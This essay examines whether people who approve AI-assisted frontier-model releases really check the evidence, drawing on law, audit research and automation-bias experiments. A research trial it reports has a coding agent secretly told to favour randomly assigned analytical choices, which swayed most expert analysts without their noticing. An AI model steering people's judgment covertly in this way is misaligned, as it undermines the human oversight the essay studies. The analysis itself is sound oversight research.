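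New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The tougher bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for complying with the safety protocol, which is a different job from deciding whether to release a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

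Two newer state laws add outside checks. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, provides for independent verification organisations. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who tests the evidence would do some of the checking that a company officer might skip. That could make it less dangerous for an officer to sign without reading the evidence, but an annual audit will often come after the release.

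Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks (those large enough to affect society as a whole) acceptable. They must assign responsibility for managing, monitoring and overseeing these risks at different levels of the company, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed and describes how they made it.

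A signatory to the code would break its commitment if its risk officer had no access to the test results, but might not if the officer had full access and never used it. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Decision it covers | Who decides or checks | Who carries the duty or penalty | Standard for examining the evidence |
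|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer's review before release or extensive internal use | The developer; no officer named | The developer, up to $1 million per violation | Whatever the developer's framework sets |
| SB 813 (California) | Outside verification | Independent verification organisations | The verification organisations | Concerns the outside verifiers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | The developer; no approving officer named | The developer, up to $1 million for a first violation | None set for an approver |
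| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual audit of the developer | An independent auditor, from 2028 | The developer | Concerns the audit |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Whether risks are acceptable enough to proceed | The provider, which assigns responsibility internally | The provider, through fines under the AI Act | Those responsible must have resources and information |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Emergency orders | The Secretary of Commerce | The developer | Concerns evaluations and outside verification |
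| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Emergency orders | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer | Concerns the emergency |
| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | Release of an advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer, which would need approval | Concerns government evaluations |

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each name a member of the president's cabinet and give that person power to intervene, but neither names the person who approves inside the company. Of the bills in the table, only the MONITOR Act would put a public official in charge of approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The article also described a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI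 companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

Making the company liable doesn't ensure that anyone reads the evidence, because a $1 million fine may be too small to make the company care much whether anyone does. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, according to Rijo, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

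Legislators also lack the information to write a stricter rule. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed laws largely do not require companies to disclose how much of their research, review and decision-making they have handed to AI. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require reports on how far AI has automated this research. Such reports would show how much AI had done before a person approved the result, but not what the person did.

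### How courts recognise a formality

Data protection law has dealt with this problem for longer, because a company can often escape a rule on automated decisions by claiming that a human made them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It doesn't apply if a human really made the decision. Fully automated decisions are allowed in some cases, but the person affected can usually then demand that a human review the decision.

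European regulators warned in 2018 guidance that a token gesture would not count as human involvement. The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Courts then had to decide how to apply these requirements.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, which gave each consumer a score predicting how likely they were to repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if the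 score didn't count as a decision, the two companies could divide the process so that neither owed the applicant an explanation of the score.

The court based its judgment on what actually determined the result rather than on who had the right to decide. Economists make the same distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what is decided. If a safety officer approves every model that AI agents call safe, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the agents' finding is the decision.

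A court would need to look at more than the rate of agreement, however. Suppose the agents recommend release 20 times and the officer agrees 20 times. He may have signed without reading, or he may have spent ten hours on each assessment and found that the agents were right. To tell which, the court would have to know what he did before agreeing, or what he would have done with a bad recommendation.

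In April 2023 rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the humans involved had done. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that staff on a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated. The court also required Ola to explain its automated treatment of drivers, including its use of a score for the probability of fraud.

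The Uber ruling is useful for model releases because it required Uber to prove what its team had contributed, not just that the team had the right job title. An AI developer in the same position would need a record of which files the approver had opened, what questions he had asked and whether the answers had changed anything. Anthropic keeps the internal comments on its risk reports, which might supply part of such a record, but comments from colleagues don't show whether the approver was paying attention.

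Britain has since put the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify. The test is hard to predict because ministers can easily update it, and they could loosen it if companies found it expensive.

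California's privacy regulator wrote the most concrete version, in regulations that it finalised in 2025. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about such matters as a person's job, housing, loan or medical care. A business avoids that label if a human is involved, and the human must meet three conditions:

1. They know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
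2. They review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition matters most. An experienced manager with full authority to reject a recommendation would still fail if he never analysed it, or if he studied only the output when other information was relevant. The conditions don't specify how much time a review should take, however. A qualified and authorised reviewer with 400 cases to clear in a day might have about a minute for each.

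The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. They must be able to understand a system's limits, override it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027.

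### Do the tests apply to releasing a model?

None of these tests covers a decision to release a frontier model. The GDPR and the British act protect the person a decision is about, and California's regulations cover listed decisions about consumers, including workers. Releasing a model may endanger millions of people, but it isn't a decision about any one of them. The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to people using high-risk systems, and its list of those systems doesn't include an AI agent that drafts a safety assessment for its developer.

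If a bank uses AI to refuse someone a loan in California, it matters legally whether a human analysed the output. No equivalent rule applies to an executive who approves a model's release after the developer has used AI to conclude that the model won't help anyone make a biological weapon.

One practical reason is that a borrower who is refused a loan knows about it and has a reason to complain, and a court can examine that one file. But people aren't told when an executive's decision slightly raises their risk of a pandemic, so someone else, such as a regulator with access to the company's records, would have to invoke the test on the public's behalf. The outside auditors in Illinois might be able to do this if their audits covered how approvers reach decisions.

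A legislature could adapt California's three conditions fairly easily. The officer who signs would have to understand the kinds of test in the assessment, analyse the agents' findings along with other relevant evidence, and have the power to block the release. For the hypothetical assessment with 40 claims, the first condition would rule out an officer who couldn't tell a capability test from a test of safeguards. The second would rule out an officer who only glanced at the summary, and probably also one who read the whole assessment but nothing else, because the logs are relevant evidence too.

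The third condition is complicated in practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to approve deployments, and presumably to withhold approval. But his ability to hold back a flagship model for a month, with customers waiting and a rival about to launch, depends on the chief executive and the board. Li and colleagues' requirement that the signer have enough time would help, because an officer who receives the assessment the evening before a launch has little practical power to stop it.

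Even the adapted test would not require the officer to do the research. The regulators who wrote these rules wanted a person who could understand a result and change it, but they let the machine do the calculation. "Other relevant information" could come from a colleague who had repeated two of the tests, or from an outside evaluator such as METR. It could even come from a second AI system, but the officer would then need some reason to think the second system didn't share the first one's mistakes.

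## Does personal responsibility make people check what they sign?

An officer who has the evidence, the time to check it and the power to block a release may still sign without checking. Whether the threat of blame prevents this, as many people expect, depends partly on what he would gain by checking. Economists have studied this question in ordinary companies.

### Approving what you haven't examined

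In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who proposes one. Either can work to find out how the possible projects would turn out. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a project she chose blindly could be much worse. She then has only formal authority over the decision, and the subordinate has real authority.

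Within the model, approving the proposal is sensible given how little she knows. How hard she tries to learn more depends on what she would gain. Let B be her profit from the project she would choose if she knew everything, e the probability that the subordinate is informed, and a the share of B that she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite project. If she stays ignorant, she can expect a × e × B. If she becomes informed, she gets B. Becoming informed is therefore worth

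(1 − a × e) × B.

If the subordinate is informed 90 percent of the time and his favourite projects bring his superior 80 percent of B, becoming informed herself is worth 28 percent of B to her. If those figures rise to 99 and 95 percent, it is worth only 6 percent. A rational superior therefore checks less as her subordinates become more capable and their goals move closer to hers. AI agents that improved in both ways would have the same effect on a release officer.

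Overload and urgency also reduce checking. A superior who supervises too many projects approves many that she would have rejected if she had studied them, and one in a hurry investigates only briefly. Aghion and Tirole mention outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished thesis before getting involved, and then usually have to accept it. Sharing the decision among several owners can reduce checking further, because each gains only part of the benefit and may leave the work to the others.

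People at AI companies have far more to review than they can read. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. They also quote the company's estimate that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Anyone trying to speed up the research will notice when a reviewer takes an extra day.

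In the model, one reason for a boss to leave subordinates alone is that people who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. This reason probably doesn't apply to AI agents, which are unlikely to get discouraged in this way.

Aghion and Tirole also explain, in a footnote, how an uninformed superior can still use her authority. If one of the possible projects would lose money, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has shown that his proposal isn't that one. A release officer could likewise refuse to sign until the agents had ruled out the worst dangers. But this works only if he, or someone he trusts, can check their evidence.

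### What checking is worth to the signer

Suppose an officer has to sign a safety assessment that has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious fault. If he checks, he finds such a fault 60 percent of the time. If he signs off on a fault, there is a 20 percent chance that someone traces it to him and he pays a $1 million penalty. An officer who signs without checking can expect to lose 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $10,000. Checking prevents 60 percent of that loss, so it is worth up to $6,000 to him.

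If better AI cuts the chance of a fault to 0.5 percent, checking is worth only $600. Suppose the ten hours he would spend checking the 40 claims are worth $2,000 to him. He would have checked the earlier assessment but won't check this one, although his legal liability is the same.

| Situation | Chance of a fault | Chance that checking finds it | Chance that someone traces a missed fault to him | Penalty | Value of checking to him |
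|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 5% | 60% | 20% | $1 million | $6,000 |
| Better AI | 0.5% | 60% | 20% | $1 million | $600 |
| Better AI, subtler faults | 0.5% | 30% | 20% | $1 million | $300 |
| Better AI, certain tracing | 0.5% | 60% | 100% | $1 million | $3,000 |
| Better AI, higher penalty | 0.5% | 60% | 20% | $10 million | $6,000 |

Checking less often would be reasonable if a fault hurt nobody else. But suppose a missed fault would cost the public $1 billion. Even with the better AI, the check is worth $3 million to the public (0.005 × 0.6 × $1 billion), but the officer still has no financial reason to spend $2,000 on it.

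Raising the penalty to $10 million would restore the original incentive in theory, but few officers could pay that much, and companies commonly insure their officers or cover their legal costs. Tracing every fault to the officer who signed would help without ruining anyone, but a fault in a safety assessment may never cause visible harm, and then nobody looks for it.

The calculation also leaves out some reasons not to look. An officer who finds a fault has to hold up the launch and defend the delay to his colleagues, and he loses the excuse that he didn't know. But conscience and professional pride make some people check even when no one would know if they hadn't, so the calculation can't predict what a particular officer will do.

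### Auditors who sign their own names

Auditing comes close to a real test, because several countries have changed the rules on whose name appears on an audit report. In many countries, it used to be only the firm's. The partner in charge of an audit, much like an officer approving a long assessment, can't personally repeat the team's work.

Britain began requiring the audit partner's own signature for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British accounts before and after the change, using companies in the United States and other European countries as controls. After the change, companies made fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that can disguise poor profits, and auditors expressed reservations about the accounts more often. Audit fees also rose. These results suggest that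 the requirement led auditors to check more, though the financial crisis was disrupting company accounts at the same time and may have affected Britain differently from the control countries.

The Netherlands introduced a similar signature requirement before Britain did, so Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) used British companies as the control group in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*. They found no substantial change in audit quality, and their statistical tests suggested that they would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

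The United States adopted a weaker rule. For reports issued from 31 January 2017, audit firms had to name the partner on a separate form within 35 days, but partners continued to sign only the firm's name on the report. The audit regulator had proposed a personal signature because it believed "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. The firms objected that partners already had reputations to protect and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits.

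In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Cunningham, Li and colleagues tested the American rule. (Li also worked on the British study.) Fees and several measures of audit quality changed from the previous year, but this could have had other causes, so the researchers used two control groups. One was large companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting, so the new form revealed little. The other was companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule took effect.

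In these comparisons, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant effect. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their accounts somewhat sooner, relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4 percent compared with the companies that had already named their partners, but not significantly compared with the other group. The study covered only the first year, and its estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest effects.

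The evidence on paid checking is therefore mixed. Fees rose in Britain and perhaps slightly in the United States, but higher fees don't necessarily mean more hours of work. A partner who fears a lawsuit may charge more for the risk without doing any more checking. He may also order work that protects him without making the accounts more reliable, such as consulting a colleague about a question he could have answered himself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which named partners collect more evidence than they should.

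The American result fits the signer's calculation fairly well. Partners there already faced private lawsuits and penalties from their regulator, so putting their names on an online form probably added very little to what they had to lose. A rule that named a release officer in a public register would have more effect if nobody could previously identify or punish him.

### Certifying accounts and medicines

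After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company must certify that they have reviewed its financial reports and that, to their knowledge, the reports contain no material falsehood. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

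Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies' manipulation of accounting entries increased until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed and then declined. But companies then made more changes to the business itself to meet profit targets, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Certification, the new audit regulator that the act created, and the fear left by the scandals may each have contributed to the decline in accounting manipulation.

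The act created paid checking work, much of it through a separate section that requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and, at larger companies, auditors to test them. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. Executives also began asking the managers below them to sign their own certificates. This can lead someone closer to the facts to check them, but it can also add signatures without any more checking.

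The words "to their knowledge" protect an executive who hasn't checked the accounts. At HealthSouth, a healthcare company, five former chief financial officers pleaded guilty over a large accounting fraud. Prosecutors charged the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with crimes that included certifying false accounts. His defence was that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A fair law needs some such defence, but a signer who can safely say he didn't know has less reason to find out. Legislators can narrow the defence by also punishing people for failing to make reasonable enquiries.

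European medicines law puts more emphasis on the signer's expertise. A "Qualified Person", who must have a relevant degree and practical experience, certifies each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who fails in these duties. EU manufacturing guidelines let the Qualified Person rely on trained staff and the manufacturer's quality system instead of personally doing the tests or reviewing every record. But they must have ongoing assurance that this reliance is justified, and they can't leave the certification to someone without the qualification.

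Trade in medicines also shows that much of the work behind a signature can stop while the signature is still required. EU law normally requires a full laboratory analysis of batches imported from outside the EU. In 2019 the EU and the United States completed an agreement to rely on each other's factory inspections, and importers could stop repeating those tests on many American medicines. A Qualified Person still had to certify every batch. The duty to test had created the paid laboratory work, and most of that work could stop once regulators accepted somebody else's results.

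Medicines regulators also inspect factories and set manufacturing standards, so it is hard to tell how many bad batches the certificates have stopped. But the certificates do give a manufacturer a reason to employ someone who understands the tests.

### A minute per affidavit

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home. An employee usually signs an affidavit, a sworn statement claiming personal knowledge of the debt. After the housing market collapsed, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits. In 2010 the public learned that an employee of GMAC Mortgage had testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or more than one a minute in a 160-hour working month, without checking most of their contents.

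Formally, he was personally responsible, since lying under oath is a crime. But he didn't have the knowledge he swore to have, and his employer's system gave him no time to acquire it. He also had little reason to expect questions. Most homeowners didn't contest the case, and judges generally took the affidavits at face value. Most borrowers were behind on their payments, so an affidavit picked at random would probably have been right about that. It could still be wrong about the amount owed or which company owned the loan.

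The practice became a scandal after lawyers for homeowners questioned the employee under oath. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010. In 2012 the five largest companies that handled mortgage payments agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. The settlement required people who signed affidavits to review the records first, and it prohibited pay that encouraged them to rush. These terms addressed the conditions under which people signed, which the threat of a perjury charge had not changed.

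### Three hundred thousand denials

Many states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The company's software compared each diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments and flagged the mismatches. A former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

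Internal records showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings.

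Cigna's doctors had the training to judge a claim and the formal authority to approve it. Former employees said the doctors didn't see the patients' records. Cigna sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled, so they were accountable for their speed. ProPublica describes no comparable score for whether the denials were right.

The company had little to lose from mistakes either. It expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got a $350 bill for a blood test and appealed twice before an outside doctor found that the test had been necessary. If 5 percent of patients with $350 bills appealed and all of them won, an insurer would still save an average of $332.50 per bill, before the cost of handling the appeals. Reviewing a claim by hand before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars.

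Some patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed because Cigna's own health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News. That written promise gave the patients something to enforce, and a developer's published safety framework might do the same under California law. By August 2026, three years after the patients sued, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the parties were still gathering evidence, according to the *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026). A doctor clearing 50 cases in ten seconds would probably not have worried about a judgment that was years away.

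### When people look and still miss the error

A signer can also check only superficially and still accept a machine's mistakes. Psychologists divide errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, either without consulting other information or despite information that contradicts it.

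Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

The aid failed to report six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this advice an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

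On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right about 94 percent of the time, so they didn't do this out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. The aid also improved their overall performance, to about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. So people may be right to use an aid and still be bad at catching its errors. A better average is of little use to a release officer, whose job is to catch the rare serious error.

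Adding a second person may not make checking more reliable. In a related experiment, Skitka and other researchers found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss unreported events (omission errors) and follow wrong advice (commission errors). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Companies that require two approvers can't assume that the second will catch what the first missed, especially if both start from the same AI summary.

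In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether making people accountable would reduce these errors. Students flying a similar simulation made fewer omission and commission errors when told they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when told they would be accountable for their response speed or for tracking the target. The result suggests that Cigna's scorecards would have encouraged the wrong kind of effort even if the doctors had been able to see the files.

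Accountability also helped in a simulated combat task with 52 students, described in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Students made more mistakes with a decision aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

Professional pilots didn't respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-style accountability in simulated flights and found that imposing it had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Professionals may also already feel so responsible that another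 reminder adds little, as the American audit firms argued about their partners.

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the students could find the right answer by glancing at a gauge. An officer checking a safety assessment has no gauge that is always right, so the same effort may not be enough.

### What would make a release officer check?

The strongest incentive is probably the expectation that someone will ask about this particular assessment. An officer who knows that a regulator may pick three of the 40 claims and ask how he verified them has to prepare for questions about any of them. The regulator would have to ask even when nothing had gone wrong, because waiting for harm leaves most faults untraced. It should also ask how he reached his decision, since an officer judged only by the outcome can hope to be lucky.

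He would also need access to the logs, and enough time to use them before the launch date was fixed. Both the mortgage employee and Cigna's doctors lacked these, and a larger penalty would not have given them more time per case. If the company punished him for delays but not for mistakes, it would give him an incentive to sign. He might then take the blame for a disaster he had little chance to prevent, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

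Even an officer with time and access will be tempted to stop checking as AI improves and he finds nothing wrong month after month. A company could keep him alert by planting errors. Airport security services already use software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose the company put a false claim in one assessment out of ten and took $50,000 from the officer's bonus whenever he missed it. At the same 60 percent detection rate, checking would be worth another 0.1 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $3,000, to him. Adding the $600 from real faults brings the total to $3,600, which is more than the $2,000 the check costs him.

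Planted errors resemble mistakes that someone has already thought of, so an officer could become good at finding them and still miss a new kind of failure. The company would also have to correct every planted claim before anyone relied on the assessment.

None of these incentives requires the officer to do the checking alone. He could pay two engineers to rerun the virology tests and read the unclear transcripts, as an audit partner sends a team to count the stock. If he expected hard questions, he would have a reason to hire them and to read what they found.

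## Do experts who work with AI still reach their own judgment?

An officer can read every log behind a safety assessment and still decide what the AI would have decided. Reading the logs helps him find false claims, but some choices have more than one defensible answer, such as whether an odd transcript shows confusion or deception. On those choices, he can adopt the AI's preference without making a mistake.

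### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of this kind of influence, in October 2026. The researchers, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy.

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary advisory service. Its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent. Each analyst spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four analytical decisions:

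- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or to compare their levels and adjust for other differences
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms only or on the full membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

The fifth decision was the recommendation. A competent analyst could defend either option each time, but each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. An analyst who found a gain of 6 percent with one measure might find 2 percent with another, and the board's threshold lay in between.

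According to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Nobody told the analysts about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

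On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had no influence. About 86 percent of analysts chose a given option when the agent favoured it and about 14 percent did when it favoured the other, a difference that Herdagdelen and colleagues report as an effect of 72 percentage points. Among analysts who had already taken a side when the agent gave its opinion, 60 percent switched if it disagreed with them, 53 points more than if it agreed.

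When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but they may not have known where their reasons came from, or may not have thought it worth mentioning. Either way, a release officer who answered a regulator's questions like this would be giving the AI's justification as his own, perhaps sincerely.

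### How the influence worked

The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time if the lean had no effect. They also seemed 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but that result could also be due to chance.

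These weaker results are less reassuring than they look, because the analysts had already made the four decisions that produced the estimate, and an agent that shapes those decisions can influence the conclusion without arguing for it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's leans on those four decisions to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or discontinuing the service. The predictions were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer.

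Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called the result a classic case of subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent made its arguments openly and the analysts could have rejected any of them. But it argued for only one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. On 77 percent of the decisions, it gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a side. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, KIberblick reports.

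People influence each other in this way too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations shifted towards those prices as much as students' valuations did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. Nobody in Anthropic's trial got the same advice from a human colleague, so the trial can't show whether analysts defer more to AI than to a confident co-worker.

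The trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the usual protection against adjusting a plan to fit the results, although it would take a lot of adjusting to produce an effect of 72 points.

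The agent is also unusual because it was told to take a side, though perhaps less unusual than one would expect. When the researchers ran it without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many teams use the same model, they could all make the same debatable choices and take their agreement as confirmation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, relays the researchers' warning that this could make AI safety reviews less independent of one another.

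### Fewer errors with the agent

Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI. According to IT之家, 55 percent of their analyses contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The analysts working without AI took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those using the agent.

These figures suggest that banning agents to protect people's judgment could greatly reduce accuracy. But the analysts chose their own group, and those who declined to use AI may have differed in skill or working methods. The percentages also correspond to about six of 11 analysts and three of 50, so a couple of unusual analysts would change them noticeably.

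The comparison doesn't contradict the main result, because the agent could reduce errors in the code while deciding what the code measured. A release officer whose agents worked this way would receive an assessment that had fewer mistakes but depended more on choices no person had thought about.

The evidence that expertise protects people is mixed. In Anthropic's trial, research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with the same AI tool while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less. The two findings could both hold if expertise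 helps people notice that an answer is wrong, but not that it is only one of two reasonable answers.

### Forty heart sounds

Experts don't always notice wrong answers either. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 48 people they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 percent accurate when its makers checked it.

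The researchers then made the AI less accurate. It was right 90 percent of the time in the first ten recordings, 60 percent in the next ten, then 50 percent, and never in the last ten. In those last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from about 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. In the last block, the AI always chose the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants agreed with it whenever they were wrong, about 42 percent of the time.

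Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Researchers call this "cognitive forcing", and many people propose it as a way to reduce deference to AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it didn't. In the final block, participants who answered first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. With only 24 people in each group, the gap may be partly due to chance, but the results show no sign of the predicted improvement.

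Participants' first answers in that group didn't become less accurate as the AI got worse, but participants became less confident in them, and some gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who had heard the AI was 96 percent accurate blamed themselves when they disagreed with it. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

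In this laboratory task, participants knew nothing else about the patient, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems would. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, although the steady accuracy of the first answers counts against that. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the study, Neely (2026) doubts that a credit officer or junior lawyer who approves an agent's work 50 times a day would do better. A release officer makes fewer decisions and can take longer over each. But he probably works with an AI that is nearly always right, so he gets little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

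### When is it reasonable to defer?

Deferring to a more accurate adviser is often sensible. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time about whether a safety test was valid, an officer is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 19 percent of tests (0.95 × 0.2), and only the officer is right on 4 percent (0.05 × 0.8). When they disagree, the AI is right about 83 percent of the time, so an officer who knows this should change his mind every time.

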